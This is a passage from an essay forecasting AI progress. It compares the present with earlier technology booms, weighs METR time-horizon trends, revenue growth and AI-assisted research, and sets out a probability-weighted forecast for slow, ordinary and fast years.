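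The earlier booms also support forecasting capability, use and visible change separately, because in each of them at least one measure changed while another didn't. AI now shows the same pattern. Wiblin describes a café in Stockholm that Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, opened with an AI manager. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it ordered 120 eggs that the café had no way to cook, and in two months the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. That is much better than AI agents could have done a year or two before, but far short of what the time horizons quoted for programming would suggest. Wiblin says nobody has a good way to tell whether AI is improving faster at tidy tasks or at messy ones like this, so a forecaster can't assume that both are improving at the same rate.

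Revenue is a fairly good measure of AI use, but its growth over a short period can be very misleading. Over five and a half months in early 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised 8,400%. Wiblin points out that at that rate, its revenue would match the world's current GDP by early 2028. The AI Futures Project instead assumed growth of five to seven times a year, which is less than Anthropic's average over several years.

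A single quiet or busy year should change a forecast only a little, partly because people easily treat a memorable year as typical. A single record result should also change it only a little. When METR published its result for Mythos Preview in May, Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that the model was close to trend on the broader Epoch index. Later results have confirmed the growth on METR's tasks, but his point about reliability still holds.

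### Where the comparison is weak

AI companies release new models much faster than chipmakers or telecoms companies could replace their equipment. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. *2027*, by The Random Archivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. If the length of a lull depends on the number of attempts rather than the number of years, the three-year pauses in chip density growth could correspond to a few months in AI. However, some of what AI depends on still changes slowly. A company that releases five versions of a model in a year can't build five generations of data centres in the same time.

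A more serious difference is that AI now helps to improve AI, whereas fibre-optic cables and online shops weren't used to design their successors. METR guessed that this help accounted for most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. According to Infobae, METR also saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. If the help keeps growing, forecasts based on the past average will be too low and will understate the chance of the fast outcomes.

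Computer chips are a partial counterexample. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet transistor counts now double more slowly than they did in the 1960s, because the problems got harder as the tools got better. Wiblin reports a similar story from an AI researcher, who said some work that took a year of a PhD a decade ago now takes an afternoon. The pace of AI progress stayed roughly constant over that decade.

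Direct tests of AI as a researcher have also had mixed results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Volunteers had already made it 33 times faster in 82 steps, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each further 1%. With up to $10,000 per attempt, the two best AI models gained about 1% and 1.5%. Newer models would probably do better, and the volunteers had already made the easy improvements, but the result still suggests that help with coding doesn't translate directly into better ideas.

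The dot-com boom, the lull after it and the pandemic are only three cases. They can show that use and investment sometimes diverge, or that a growth rate can change suddenly, but not how often either happens. The larger samples are better for estimating frequency, but none of them includes a technology that does a large share of its own research.

### A forecast for the next 12 months

A simple forecast for METR's time horizon can extend the trend while allowing for some of this uncertainty. At a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, the horizon would double about 2.8 times in a year and grow about sevenfold. The more recent estimate of 3.6 months would give tenfold growth, but the 131-day estimate uses a longer record and is less sensitive to one good year.

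Suppose there is a 25% chance of a slow year with 1 doubling, a 50% chance of an ordinary year with 2.8, and a 25% chance of a fast year with 4.5. These weights are illustrative judgements, not estimates from data. The average is

$$0.25\times 1 + 0.5\times 2.8 + 0.25\times 4.5 \approx 2.8,$$

almost exactly the same as the trend. But the outcomes now run from twofold growth to about 23-fold. Starting from one working week in November 2026, the horizon a year later would be two weeks, seven weeks or 23 weeks.

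This range is modest compared with those of other technologies. Relative to its average growth, the forecast varies about as much as Farmer and Lafond's estimate for the cost of transistors, one of the steadiest technologies in their sample. Memory chips varied nearly twice as much. A forecaster who thinks AI is less predictable than transistors should shift more probability to the slow and fast years.

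The weights should also depend on what happened last year, if slow years tend to follow slow ones. Farmer and Lafond's best-fitting correlation between one year's growth and the next was about 0.45. After a year with only 1 doubling, which is 1.8 below average, the expected growth for the next year would then be

$$2.8 - 0.45\times 1.8 \approx 2.0$$

doublings. The table gives weights that produce roughly this average, and the equivalent after a fast year.

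| Previous year | Weight on 1 doubling | Weight on 2.8 | Weight on 4.5 | Average doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, or no persistence | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.8 |
| Slow | 55% | 35% | 10% | 2.0 |
| Fast | 10% | 35% | 55% | 3.6 |

After a slow year, the most likely outcome falls from sevenfold growth to twofold, but growth still has a 45% chance of returning to at least the ordinary rate. If the evidence for persistence is weaker than this, as it was for electronic components, the weights should stay closer to those in the first row.

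Progress in 2026 doesn't call for much adjustment. The increase from Opus 4.5's revised 320 minutes to GPT-6 Astra's working week is about 2.9 doublings in at most a year, which is ordinary or a little fast. That is surprising, because many people experienced the year as a sudden acceleration. A forecaster who expects AI's help with research to keep growing could reasonably move some weight from the slow year to the fast one. Someone more worried about a financing slump could do the opposite, though mainly for 2028.

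Persistence matters more over three years. If each year is independent, the chance of three slow years in a row is 0.25³, or 1.6%. With the weights in the table, it is 0.25 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 7.6%. The chance of three fast years rises by the same amount, so the range widens at both ends.

By 2029 the time horizon may no longer be a useful measure. Three slow years would bring it to eight weeks, and three ordinary years to about seven working years. Cotra doubts that many tasks of that length exist, because people divide most large projects into pieces that each take a few weeks. An AI that could reliably do those pieces, and keep good enough records to fit them together, might manage a project of almost any size, or it might keep failing at the planning, as the café's manager did. It therefore makes more sense to forecast something that will still have a clear meaning in 2029, such as the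 share of a company's research tasks that AI completes without help, or whether an AI-run café makes a profit.
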